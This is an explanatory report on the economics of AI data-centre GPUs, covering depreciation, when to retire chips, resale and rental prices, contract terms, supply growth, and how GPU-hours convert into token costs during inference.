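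Even when a GPU is depreciated over the right number of years, the accounts can mislead if its income falls as it ages. Zeoli considers an H100 bought in 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and rented out 70% of the time. After running costs, it earned $32,500 in its first year, and he expects it to earn about $12,000 a year in years four to six. Straight-line depreciation over six years charges $6,667 a year, which is 21% of the GPU's cash income in the first year and 56% in the last. A fast-growing fleet contains mostly young GPUs, so its accounts look better than they would if it stopped growing. In Zeoli's model, depreciation equals 31% of cash income for a fleet that grows by 50% a year and 40% for one that doesn't grow, although every GPU in both fleets has the same lifetime profit.

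### Rajgopal's three questions

Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, argues that the dispute mixes up three questions:

- Does the company spread the cost of its chips over too long a period?
- Does it spend enough to keep up with its competitors?
- Does the investment earn more than it costs to fund?

Burry's $176 billion figure concerns how companies spread the cost of chips over time. Evidence that old chips still work is relevant, but it doesn't settle over how many years companies should spread that cost, because a GPU can run for six years and lose most of its earning power in the first two.

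To stay competitive, an AI company may have to spend more on equipment than it records as depreciation. Rajgopal uses Warren Buffett's idea of maintenance spending, the amount a company must invest just to hold its competitive position and sales volume. If rivals buy more efficient chips, a company may have to buy them too, even if its old ones still work and aren't fully depreciated. Brightman, an investor, makes a similar argument in Fortune's April article. Steel mills and railway tracks lasted 40 to 45 years, whereas AI companies must keep replacing their equipment, and he thinks they can spend enormous sums defending their positions without creating value for shareholders.

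What matters most for payback is whether the investment earns more than its cost of capital, and depreciation is little help in judging that. Under American rules, a company usually tests equipment in groups, and writes a group down only if the total cash it expects from it, without discounting, is less than its value in the accounts. A data centre could therefore return its purchase price over six years, earn its investors nothing more, and never need a write-down.

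Rajgopal also distinguishes four ways to value a chip. Historical cost is what the company paid, less depreciation. Value in use is what the chip will earn inside the business, exit value is what a buyer would pay for it today, and replacement value is what the same computing capability would cost now. These values can differ widely for the same chip. A specialised GPU might have a low exit value because it has few potential buyers, but still earn its owner a good income. If a new chip does twice the work for the same price, the older chip's replacement value halves.

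Rajgopal reconstructed Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data to find out how much an outsider can learn, and published his assumptions in a spreadsheet. He chose Meta because it has disclosed more about its chip numbers than its rivals have and doesn't rent out computing power, which makes its accounts easier to read. If investors know how many chips of each age a company has, they can recalculate its depreciation for any assumed chip life and estimate the cost of replacing the fleet. It is harder to work out whether the chips earn their cost of capital, because Meta's advertising income also depends on its software, data and engineers. Rajgopal wants companies to publish enough information for investors to test each of his questions separately.

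### When to retire an old chip

If the site has spare power, the owner should keep an old GPU, whatever it originally cost, as long as its hourly income, *R*₀, exceeds the hourly cost of keeping it, *c*₀. This cost includes electricity, repairs, any rent for space that the owner could give up, and what the owner loses by not selling the GPU now.

A six-year-old A100 easily passes this test. Zeoli puts its running cost at about 40 cents an hour, mostly for space in someone else's data centre, while it rents for at least $1.02. Cao and colleagues found that a used A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory sold for about $1,900 in March 2026. If that price halves over the next year, an owner who keeps the GPU loses $950 of resale value, plus the $190 they could have earned by selling it now and investing the money at 10%. Together these add 13 cents an hour, so the GPU must earn about 53 cents an hour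 to be worth keeping. Once its resale value is negligible, it only has to earn 40 cents. If its rent fell from $1.02 by 18% a year, roughly the average decline since 2020, it would reach 40 cents in nearly five years. At 30% a year, it would take about two and a half.

A working V100 may be worth running for a small model but not for a large one, even if its owner got it for free. Cao and colleagues estimate that, on an average electricity grid, second-hand systems can cause about four times the carbon emissions per token of current hardware when running a model with 8 billion parameters, and over 40 times with a 70-billion-parameter model. Most of the difference must come from electricity, because reused chips need no new manufacturing. Electricity accounts for 7% of the campus's break-even rent. If an old chip used four times as much electricity per token as a new GPU, that electricity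 would therefore cost about 30% of the new GPU's full cost per token, which leaves room for a profit. At 40 times, the electricity alone would cost nearly three times the new GPU's full cost per token.

When power is scarce, keeping an old GPU also means giving up what a new one could earn from the same electricity. Let *w*₀ and *w*₁ be the power that an old and a new GPU need, in kilowatts. The new GPU earns *R*₁ an hour, costs *c*₁ to run and has an hourly equipment charge of *k*₁, which covers its purchase price and the return its investors require. The profit it could make from each kilowatt-hour is

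*λ* = (*R*₁ − *c*₁ − *k*₁) ÷ *w*₁

The owner should keep the old GPU only while

*R*₀ > *c*₀ + *λ* × *w*₀

If *λ* is zero or negative, new GPUs would be no better use of the power, and the rule is the same as for a site with spare power. The formula leaves out the cost of the building and power connection because the owner has already paid for them and either GPU can use them.

Suppose the old GPU draws 0.8 kilowatts, including cooling. Running it costs about 26 cents an hour, made up of electricity at the campus's price and 20 cents of other operating costs. The new GPU is the campus's GB300, which draws 2.37 kilowatts and costs 39 cents an hour to run on the same basis. Its equipment charge is $2.00 an hour, or $3.39 in the first year if its owner expects rents to fall by 30% a year. The table shows the least that the old GPU must earn to be worth keeping, ignoring resale value.

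| Rent of a new GPU | Old GPU's minimum, steady rents | Old GPU's minimum, rents falling 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| $2.80 | $0.40 | $0.26 |
| $4.00 | $0.81 | $0.34 |
| $5.00 | $1.15 | $0.67 |

Replacing an old GPU that earns $1.00 an hour is worthwhile only if new GPUs rent for $5.00 an hour and the owner expects that rent to last. If new GPUs rent for $4.00, the old one still makes more profit per kilowatt-hour, 92 cents compared with 68 cents. The new GPU brings in more revenue per kilowatt-hour, $1.69 compared with $1.25, but the owner also has to recover its purchase price.

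Scarce power shortens a chip's economic life most when new chips are very profitable. Expected price falls lengthen it, because an owner who buys a new chip now must recover more of its cost in the first year. Old chips can also stay in use longer in old buildings. If a building can't cool, power or support the newest racks, new GPUs can't use the electricity freed by switching off the old ones.

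Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Better software raises *R*₀ in the formula if it lets an old GPU produce more tokens that sell at the same price. It helps less if new GPUs improve just as much, because the extra supply then lowers token prices.

Rihard Jarc of the newsletter Uncovered Alpha, quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule*, expects the current generation of chips to last less time than most people think. He argues that two large customers have kept demand for the H100 unusually high by selling AI services below cost, which they can do only while investors keep funding them. He also thinks Nvidia's move to yearly releases makes the H100's long life a poor guide to how long its successors will last. Old GPUs would earn less if the subsidies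 ended, and more efficient new chips would make them less competitive. But a fall in demand would also reduce what new chips earn, so owners might postpone replacing their old ones.

### Resale prices

Second-hand prices provide an outside check on both the accounts and the economic life. Cao and colleagues collected eBay prices for two Nvidia chips. The price of a V100 with 16 gigabytes of memory fell 99.4%, from $10,000 at its launch in May 2018 to $60 in March 2026. The price of an A100 with 40 gigabytes fell 84%, from $12,000 at its launch in May 2020 to $1,900 in March 2026.

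They fitted the prices to a curve of the form

*P*(*t*) = *P*₀ × e^(−(*t* ÷ *τ*)^*β*)

where *P*₀ is the launch price, *t* is the number of months since launch and *τ* sets how quickly the price falls. When *β* is greater than 1, the price falls by a growing percentage each year. They obtained *τ* = 48.3 and *β* = 2.43 for the V100, and *τ* = 61.7 and *β* = 4.66 for the A100. The table compares prices with the book value of a GPU that its owner bought at launch and depreciated evenly over six years. The prices at four and five years come from the fitted curves.

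| Time since launch | V100 price | V100 book value | A100 price | A100 book value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $3,700 | $3,300 | $8,800 | $4,000 |
| 5 years | $1,800 | $1,700 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| March 2026 | $60 | $0 | $1,900 | $300 |

On these figures, a six-year life was about right for a V100 bought at launch and cautious for an A100. But the curves are only a rough guide. The V100 curve gives a price of about $700 in May 2024, when Cao and colleagues bought V100s for $215 each. Neither curve has data from the first three years or so, when few used cards were for sale. The A100's price also held up during a boom in demand for AI computing, and Rajgopal warns that shortages and gluts can swing prices in such a thin market.

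Newer chips have kept more of their value so far. Cao and colleagues put the second-hand price of an H100 at $18,500, about 58% of the roughly $32,000 a new one cost in 2024.

The purchase date matters as much as the type of chip. If a company paid $12,000 for an A100 in May 2022, two years after launch, and depreciated it over six years, the chip's book value in March 2026 would still be about $4,300, more than twice the resale price. On the same schedule, a V100 bought for $10,000 in May 2020 would have had a book value of $3,300 four years later, when Cao and colleagues paid $215 for one. A company that depreciates every GPU over six years assumes that one bought late will stay useful for as long as one bought early, although newer chips will start competing with it sooner.

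## What do GPUs rent for, and what do those prices show?

In late November 2026, Nvidia's H100, a chip launched in 2022, rented for about $3 an hour. The B300, the GPU in the campus's racks, rented for about $11 an hour, and the campus breaks even at only $2.60 to $4. But owners sell most GPU time on longer contracts, and known five-year contracts pay between a quarter and a half of the short-term price. By November, new supply had also begun to push some rents down.

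### How GPU time is sold

On-demand customers pay a posted hourly price and can start and stop when they like. Spot (interruptible) rentals usually cost less because the provider can take the GPU back at short notice. Contract customers pay for every hour of a fixed term, whether or not they use the GPUs.

*The Great GPU Shortage*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers, divides the rental market by contract length. Rentals of less than three months are often leftover capacity. Contracts of three months to three years serve smaller AI companies, and the one-year price responds fastest when GPUs become scarce. AI labs dominate the four- and five-year contracts, typically renting 50 or 100 megawatts at a time (about 24,000 to 48,000 GPUs). Lenders like the steady income from these longer contracts.

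On-demand prices are a poor guide to demand because providers seldom change them. When demand weakens, more GPUs sit idle at the old price, and the provider cuts it only if too many stay idle. Contract prices move sooner because the provider and customer negotiate each one.

Customers that commit for longer normally get a discount, because the provider doesn't risk those hours going unsold. The discount can disappear in a shortage. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the data firm Silicon Data found in April 2026 that long contracts were not always cheaper than on-demand time, because some companies would pay extra to secure future capacity.

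### Why the indexes differ

In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals from neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised on-demand price was $3.53. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), which gave both figures, warned against comparing them directly. The index gives more weight to larger rentals, and large customers tend to get discounts. The median came from 36 listings by 34 providers and gives a small provider's listing the same weight as a large one's. The choice of figure affects payback estimates, since the 79-cent gap comes to about $6,900 per GPU over a year of continuous rental.

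Average prices also depend on the mix of providers. Hyperscalers charge more than neoclouds, so Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* page lists separate neocloud and hyperscaler indexes for the H100 and A100. SemiAnalysis's composite index combines prices from many kinds of provider and gives hyperscalers the most weight. In the second half of 2023, it averaged $6.62 for the H100, more than twice the price of a one-year contract.

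Indexes for the B200, the Blackwell chip that preceded the B300, have differed just as much. SemiAnalysis listed $3.68 an hour for April 2026. *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (Tunguz, 2026) put Blackwell rents at $4.08 in mid-April and reported $4.95 from Ornn, a computing marketplace that publishes an index of actual rentals. Ornn's B200 price had been $2.31 in early March. Ornn's price rose 40% in the three months to early December, from $6.38 to $8.92, while SemiAnalysis recorded only a moderate increase, according to the Chinese financial news report *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (中财网, 2026).

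A common standard may reduce the confusion. On 1 December S&P Global's Platts, which publishes benchmark prices for oil and gas, began daily assessments of rental prices for the H100, H200, B200 and B300. 吳 (2026) reported in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* that Platts prices on-demand and interruptible time separately, both per GPU-hour and per million tokens of output. Platts also has a less direct interest in rents than Ornn, which runs a marketplace, or SemiAnalysis, which helps AI labs find GPUs.

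### H100 rents since 2023

SemiAnalysis's prices for one-year H100 contracts are the longest public series for a single chip and contract length. The ranges in the table come from SemiAnalysis's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* and cover the middle half of the prices the company collected.

| Period | One-year contract | On demand | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | | |
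| First quarter of 2024 | $2.50–3.10 | | $5.78 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.85–3.15 | $3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $2.50–3.00 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | Sold out | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | Sold out | |

In early 2023 H100s were scarce, and the midpoint of the one-year range was $3.05. As more arrived, providers cut prices to keep them busy, and by October 2025 the midpoint had fallen 44% to $1.70. Many people in the industry expected prices to keep falling because Nvidia's new Blackwell chips could do the same work for much less.

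By March 2026 the rental price had instead risen to $2.35. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to the spread of open-weight models, image and video generation, and AI agents that work on long tasks. It found that some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier. Supply tightened at the same time. Memory prices rose sharply, server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of memory, and some operators delayed or abandoned projects.

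The composite index hardly moved during this rise, probably because it includes many posted prices. By February customers could no longer find on-demand H100s at those prices. But Silicon Data's founder, Carmen Li, reported in theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that the neoclouds' on-demand prices for the A100, H100 and B200 had risen 15% to 20% since January.

Prices after April come from other indexes, so small changes mean little. Ornn's H100 price rose from $2.69 in early August to $3.28 on 7 September, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The index that stood at $2.74 in October was at about $2.62 on 16 September. Either the price fell by a fifth in nine days or the two indexes measure different things.

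### Current rents and the break-even rent

The September prices in the next table are Ornn's. The latest H200, B200 and B300 prices are also Ornn's, as reported by SpaceX资讯 in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (2026) and by 中财网. The latest H100 price is from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which does not name its index. The A100 price is the lowest that Zeoli gives.

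| GPU | 7 September 2026 | Latest | Date of latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | | $1.02 | 2026 |
| H100 | $3.28 | $2.95 | 28 November |
| H200 | $4.56 | $6.53 | Late November |
| B200 | $6.75 | $8.92 | Early December |
| B300 | | $10.87 | Late November |

An H100 rented for about 70% as much as an H200 in September, but only about 45% as much by late November. The autumn boom therefore did little to raise H100 rents. The H200 has the same processor but more memory, so customers seem to have been paying largely for memory.

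The B300's rent of $10.87 an hour is more than the campus requires to recover its cost, even in the bad cases worked out earlier. For example, if 30% of hours go unsold and rents fall 30% a year, the required starting rent is $6.80. If the campus sold every hour at $10.87, its revenue would match its total cost of $97,400 per GPU in about 12 months. 中财网 gives a shorter payback of nine months for the B200. At $8.92 an hour, nine months of continuous rental brings in about $58,600, which might cover a GPU's share of a server but leaves little for the building.

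Long contracts pay much less than short ones. In October Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion, and he used $40 billion for its annual revenue. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared this revenue with what data centre companies have disclosed and found that it matches the revenue from contracts of three to six months. The last column of the table converts the newsletter's figures into hourly rents, using the campus's power draw per GPU. The lower rents apply if the megawatts cover only computing equipment, and the higher ones if they also cover cooling.

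| Contract | Length | Revenue per megawatt per year | Approximate rent per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's short contracts | 3 to 6 months | $40 million | $9.00–10.80 |
| IREN's recent contracts | 3 years | Over $20 million | Over $4.50 |
| IREN to Nvidia | 5 years | $18.2–18.7 million | $4.10–4.20 |
| Nscale's average | 5 years | $13.45 million | $3.00–3.65 |
| IREN to Microsoft | 5 years | $9.7 million | $2.20–2.60 |

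IREN and Nscale are neoclouds. A five-year contract sells every hour at a known price, so the right comparison is the campus's $2.80 an hour, which includes staff and repairs. On that basis, Nscale's average contract earns somewhat more than a 10% return, and IREN's Microsoft contract earns less unless IREN builds more cheaply than the campus. SemiAnalysis puts the return on most such projects between 13% and 19%.

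The gap between short and long contracts also suggests that few people expect current rents to last. At a 10% discount rate, a steady $4.15 for five years is worth the same as a rent that starts at $10.87 and falls by nearly 60% a year. The 60% figure isn't a forecast, because the companies signed these contracts at different times and sellers accept less in return for certainty. But an owner who could count on $10.87, or even $6, for several years would have little reason to sign a five-year contract at $4.15.

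### What high rents on old chips show

The H100's rent is good evidence that a GPU can earn back its cost faster than its owner depreciates it. Suppose an owner bought one in early 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and rented it out on three one-year contracts at the midpoint prices of $3.05, $2.80 and $1.95 an hour. After paying 60 cents an hour for electricity, space and upkeep, the owner would have made about $53,000 by early 2026, enough to recover the purchase price and earn a 10% return. Straight-line depreciation over six years would have written off only $20,000 by then, and the owner could still rent out the chip for another year at about $2.35 an hour.

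An owner who paid the same price in early 2025 missed the years when rents were highest. With contracts at $1.95 and then $2.35, that owner still needs about $1.50 an hour for three more years, until the chip is five years old. Rents are well above that now, but by 2029 the chip will compete with several newer generations.

A company buying today faces a different risk because it pays shortage prices for its equipment. When server makers raise their prices, they take part of the higher rent. If old chips rent for high prices mainly because customers can't get new ones, those rents may fall when the new ones arrive. The companies paying the rents also have to earn the money back from their own customers. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, points out that token prices fell in 2026 while GPU rents rose.

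### How fast supply is growing

Shortages limit how fast supply can grow. SemiAnalysis lists advanced chip manufacturing at the Taiwanese company TSMC, the fast memory attached to GPUs, and ordinary memory and storage. By spring 2026, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Power and buildings also limit supply, and chips that arrive before their power connection don't push rents down. S&P's research firm 451 Research estimates that the GPU servers expected to ship by the end of 2030 will need more than 60 gigawatts of additional data centre capacity.

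Even with these limits, computing capacity is growing very fast. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, total installed computing power will eventually grow at a similar rate. Newer chips have increased the capacity to run AI agents by more than the raw computing figures indicate. In November, Epoch AI estimated that this capacity had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, though it expects growth to slow.

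JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027 (quoted by Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). If we count only chips shipped from 2025 onwards and assume none are retired, there would be 88% more chips at the end of 2027 than a year earlier, and each new chip would do more work than an older one.

The first effects appeared in November, when contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell 10%, according to SemiAnalysis figures reported in 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). For most of these contracts it was the first monthly fall on record. By late November, Ornn's B300 price was 24% below its October peak. SpaceX, which rents out many GPUs, cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to $10–12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, and SpaceX offered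 them to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, well below the market price.

SemiAnalysis attributes the November fall to new supply rather than weaker demand. For most of 2026, nearly all new capacity had gone into five-year contracts, leaving few GPUs for shorter ones. Now an Nvidia programme is bringing more than 600 megawatts to market, mostly on contracts of one to three years. New American export rules are freeing about 300 megawatts that foreign customers had rented, and SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts, some of it for short-term rental. Together, this capacity would hold about 1.6 million GPUs like the campus's. That is far fewer than JPMorgan's 23.3 million chips but a lot for the short-term market, where the indexes get many of their prices.

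Two articles in The Information also give some signs of weaker demand. *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply, and *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who deal with AI startups. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says rents are still rising sharply for large clusters with fast networks and falling mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs. SpaceX both rents out GPUs and rents them from others, so Musk has an interest in how people read the market, but SpaceX was also trying to rent GB300s for its own inference at the time. Inference often runs well on small groups of GPUs, so owners who built for it may be more exposed to falling rents.

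### If capacity outgrows demand for a year

Suppose capacity grows 2.5-fold in a year, while the amount of computing that customers would buy at today's rents only doubles. If providers keep their prices unchanged, a fifth of the GPU time goes unsold. If they cut prices until they have sold all of it, the new rent depends on how strongly customers respond:

new rent ÷ old rent = (*D* ÷ *S*)^(1 ÷ *ε*)

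*D* is the growth in demand at unchanged rents, here 2, and *S* is the growth in capacity, here 2.5. The elasticity *ε* is roughly the percentage by which usage rises when rents fall by 1%. The table's last column shows the first-year rent the campus needs to break even if the fall comes after that year and rents then stay at the lower level. This figure assumes, as in the base case, that the campus sells every hour and has no other operating costs.

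| Elasticity | Fall in rent | B300, now $10.87 | H100, now $2.95 | Campus's break-even rent in year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | $9.72 | $2.64 | $2.85 |
| 1 | 20% | $8.70 | $2.36 | $3.05 |
| 0.5 | 36% | $6.96 | $1.89 | $3.60 |

Nobody knows exactly how much demand responds to rental prices. In spring 2026 SemiAnalysis called demand "relatively inelastic (for now)", because AI tools can be worth five to ten times what they cost. It therefore argued that rents had much further to rise, and it was largely right for the next six months. But inelastic demand also makes rents fall further in a glut, because lower prices attract little extra use.

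Even if demand were again growing as fast as capacity, rents would stay at the lower level until demand had outgrown capacity by the same 25%. Owners would gain little by switching off old GPUs, because an H100 rented at $1.89 an hour still earns about three times its running cost.

One such year would still leave B300 rents well above break-even. Three such years in a row, with an elasticity of 0.5, would bring rents down to about $2.85. A campus that opened then would have to sell nearly every hour at that rent for five years to recover its cost, unless its equipment had also become cheaper. Owners with five-year contracts would avoid the fall until those contracts ended, as long as their customers could keep paying.

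## How does an hour of GPU time become revenue from tokens?

A company that rents GPUs for inference earns the rent back by selling tokens. The number of tokens it gets from each GPU-hour depends largely on how many users it can serve at once. An H100 that costs $2.60 an hour can run DeepSeek-R1, a large open-weight model, for about $0.26 per million generated tokens when it is part of a large, busy cluster. The cost can reach $21 per million on a single eight-GPU server with only 16 users.

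### From prompt to answer

A GPU handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It also stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache, so it doesn't have to process the prompt again for every token of the answer. During decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

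At each decoding step, the GPU has to read the model's parameters, or weights, from memory, but it does only about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each user. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so for a hypothetical model with 30 billion parameters of one byte each, reading the weights takes 9 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.03 milliseconds. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip can read its memory, therefore limits how fast the chip generates text.

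Serving many users together spreads the cost of reading the weights. The GPU reads them once and uses them to generate the next token for everyone in the batch. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a paper for Epoch AI, starts from this formula for the time each step takes:

time per step = max(*p* × *N* ÷ *B*, 2 × *N* × *b* ÷ *C*)

*N* is the number of parameters, *p* the bytes per parameter, *B* the memory bandwidth, *b* the number of users in the batch and *C* the number of operations the chip can do per second. Reading the weights takes *p* × *N* ÷ *B* and the arithmetic takes 2 × *N* × *b* ÷ *C*. The GPU can do both at once, so the slower one sets the pace. The two are equal when

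*b* = *p* × *C* ÷ (2 × *B*)

For an H100 with one-byte parameters, that is about 295 users. In this simple model, adding users up to that number doesn't slow anyone down, so doubling the number of users within that limit halves the cost per token.

In practice, the GPU also has to store and read a separate key-value cache for each user. The next table adds half a gigabyte of cache per user to the hypothetical model and uses an hourly cost of $2.60. The last column comes from the basic formula for serving costs:

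cost per million tokens = hourly cost ÷ millions of tokens per hour

| Users at once | Data read per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.5 GB | 110 | 110 | $6.58 |
| 10 | 35 GB | 96 | 960 | $0.75 |
| 30 | 45 GB | 74 | 2,230 | $0.32 |
| 100 | 80 GB | 42 | 4,190 | $0.17 |

With 100 users, the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory are full, but the model uses only about 13% of the chip's arithmetic capacity. Longer conversations need larger caches, so fewer users fit and each step takes longer. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could have generated from 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second with a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on the length of the requests.

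### The price of speed

Large batches make tokens cheaper but slow down each user's answer. In a test for *Beyond Benchmarks*, two A800 GPUs processed 2,993 medical requests with a 32-billion-parameter model. Raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 128 cut the total cost from $0.61 to $0.17, but each user's speed fell from 31 tokens a second to 7. The paper's target for interactive use is more than 20 tokens a second. The largest batch size tested that met this target was 16, and the total cost was then $0.36.

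The same trade-off applies to newer chips at higher speeds. The next table gives costs for DeepSeek-R1 from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*. These figures assume that a hyperscaler owns the chips and that a B300 costs $2.26 an hour and a GB300 costs $2.31.

| Tokens per second, each user | B300, per million tokens | GB300, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | $0.08 | $0.05 |
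| 167 | $0.37 | $0.14 |
| 240 | $0.65 | $0.67 |

On the GB300, serving each user 2.5 times as fast costs about 13 times as much per token. The underlying costs per token appear to count prompt tokens as well as generated ones. Because the test prompts are eight times as long as the answers, the cost per generated token would be much higher.

A provider can also speed up answers by splitting the model across more GPUs, so that each reads fewer of the weights. But the GPUs then have to exchange results at every layer, which takes longer as their number grows, and eventually adding more makes answers slower. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, the fastest setup costs about three times as much per token as the cheapest, if there are enough requests to fill the batches.

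Some chips cannot generate tokens at high speeds, and others can do so only at a higher cost. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* compares chips running a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 200 tokens a second per user. A million tokens cost $1.41 on a B300 and $5.92 on the older GB200, and AMD's MI355X cannot reach that speed. An owner of older chips may therefore have to sell slower, cheaper tokens even when the chips are fully booked.

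### The DeepSeek-R1 case

DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and each token passes through eight of them. This saves arithmetic but makes large batches even more important. Different tokens use different experts, so a large batch may require the GPUs to read nearly all 671 billion parameters, as Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains, while each expert processes only about one thirty-second of the batch. Yuan and Long estimate that an H100 would need about 4,700 simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic units busy with R1, compared with about 150 for a model without experts. Both estimates assume four-bit weights.

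The solution is to spread the experts over many GPUs and send each one tokens from users across the whole cluster. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test on 12 servers with eight H100s each. With prompts of 2,000 tokens, the system generated about 2,787 tokens a second per GPU. Yuan and Long combine this with their H100 cost of $2.60 an hour:

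2,787 × 3,600 = 10.03 million tokens per hour

$2.60 ÷ 10.03 = $0.26 per million tokens

This leaves out the cost of processing prompts. LMSYS tested prefill and decoding separately, each time assuming the other phase had unlimited hardware. Its prefill servers processed about 52,300 tokens a second, which works out at 11 cents per million prompt tokens. For a request with a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, processing the prompt costs more than generating the answer. Together, they cost the provider about 70 cents per million generated tokens.

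The service was also slow. Users would have waited two to five seconds for the first token and then received about ten tokens a second. Reaching that throughput required balancing the load across GPUs, because a GPU that holds a popular expert can delay all the others. Copying and rearranging the experts made decoding 2.5 times as fast, but the engineers knew in advance which experts the test would use most, which in a live service has to be predicted from recent traffic.

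Newer hardware generates tokens much faster. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 13,386 tokens a second per GPU on the GB200, 4.8 times the H100 figure. Part of the gain comes from storing the experts' weights in four bits instead of eight. With eight bits, the GB200 generated 9,087 tokens a second, 3.3 times the H100 figure.

If tokens from both chips sell at the same price, a GPU that generates 3.3 times as many can earn 3.3 times the rent. The B200, which has the same processor as the GB200, recently rented for $8.92 an hour, 3.0 times the H100's $2.95. On this one test, the H100's rent is roughly in line with its output. It would have to fall to about $1.86 an hour to match the newer chip's rent per token when that chip runs with four-bit weights.

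### When there are too few users

A small cluster can't fill its batches. Yuan and Long consider a single server with eight H100s, which costs $21 an hour. It serves 16 users at 17 tokens a second each, or just under a million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost about $21. With 100 users at 6 tokens a second each, the cost falls to $9.41 per million tokens, but few people would accept such slow service.

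The small server's $21 is about 80 times the large cluster's $0.26. This ratio overstates the advantage of size, because the large cluster gave each user only about ten tokens a second, while the small server gave 17. Yuan and Long also favour a rival chip designed for small installations. But even the small server's lowest figure is 36 times the large cluster's.

In SemiAnalysis' tests of R1, the cost per million tokens on H100s rises from $0.59 to $2.18 as the number of simultaneous requests falls from about 95 to 16. At the same speeds per user, the cost on a GB200 system rises from $0.08 to $0.11 as requests fall from 1,554 to 333. A rack that joins 72 GPUs can handle far larger batches, but its owner needs enough users to fill them.

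Running a model on rented GPUs can cost more than buying tokens from a provider. *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* (Downing, 2026) describes a firm that paid $13,200 a month for four GPUs, or about $4.50 per GPU-hour. The monthly cost was roughly double the firm's bill for Anthropic's Claude, and the setup couldn't beat DeepSeek's own list price.

A company that owns its GPUs still pays for the hours they sit idle. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) put the five-year cost of a server with eight B300s at $1.013 million, or about $2.90 per GPU-hour. If the server does useful work only 20% of the time, each busy GPU-hour costs about $14.50. The three researchers work for Lenovo, which sells servers, but they warn that a lightly used server has a higher cost per token and that buying tokens from a cloud service may be cheaper.

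### Four meanings of utilisation

People use the word "utilisation" for at least four different measures, and a GPU can score well on one and badly on another.

| Meaning | What it measures | Common causes of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hours rented | Share of available GPU-hours that the owner sells | Gaps between tenants |
| Hours serving | Share of rented hours in which the GPU works on requests | Quiet nights, reserves for busy periods and failures |
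| Share of achievable throughput | Tokens produced while serving, compared with the most the system can sustain for that model and speed | Small batches, uneven loads |
| Share of peak arithmetic | Operations the model uses, compared with the chip's maximum | Waiting for memory or other GPUs |

Losses in rented hours, serving hours and throughput compound. If a cluster reaches 80% on each, it produces 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the tokens it could, which raises R1's cost per million generated tokens from $0.26 to $0.51.

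The share of peak arithmetic used doesn't belong in this multiplication, because the throughput figure already reflects it. At 2,787 tokens a second, R1 uses about 21% of an H100's peak 16-bit arithmetic. That is a good result for decoding, and the other 79% could not necessarily have produced more tokens. On a single server with 100 users, the share is 0.6%. An investor who sees "20% utilisation" needs to know whether it refers to peak arithmetic, where 20% can indicate a well-run cluster, or to time in use, where it means the cluster is idle 80% of the time.

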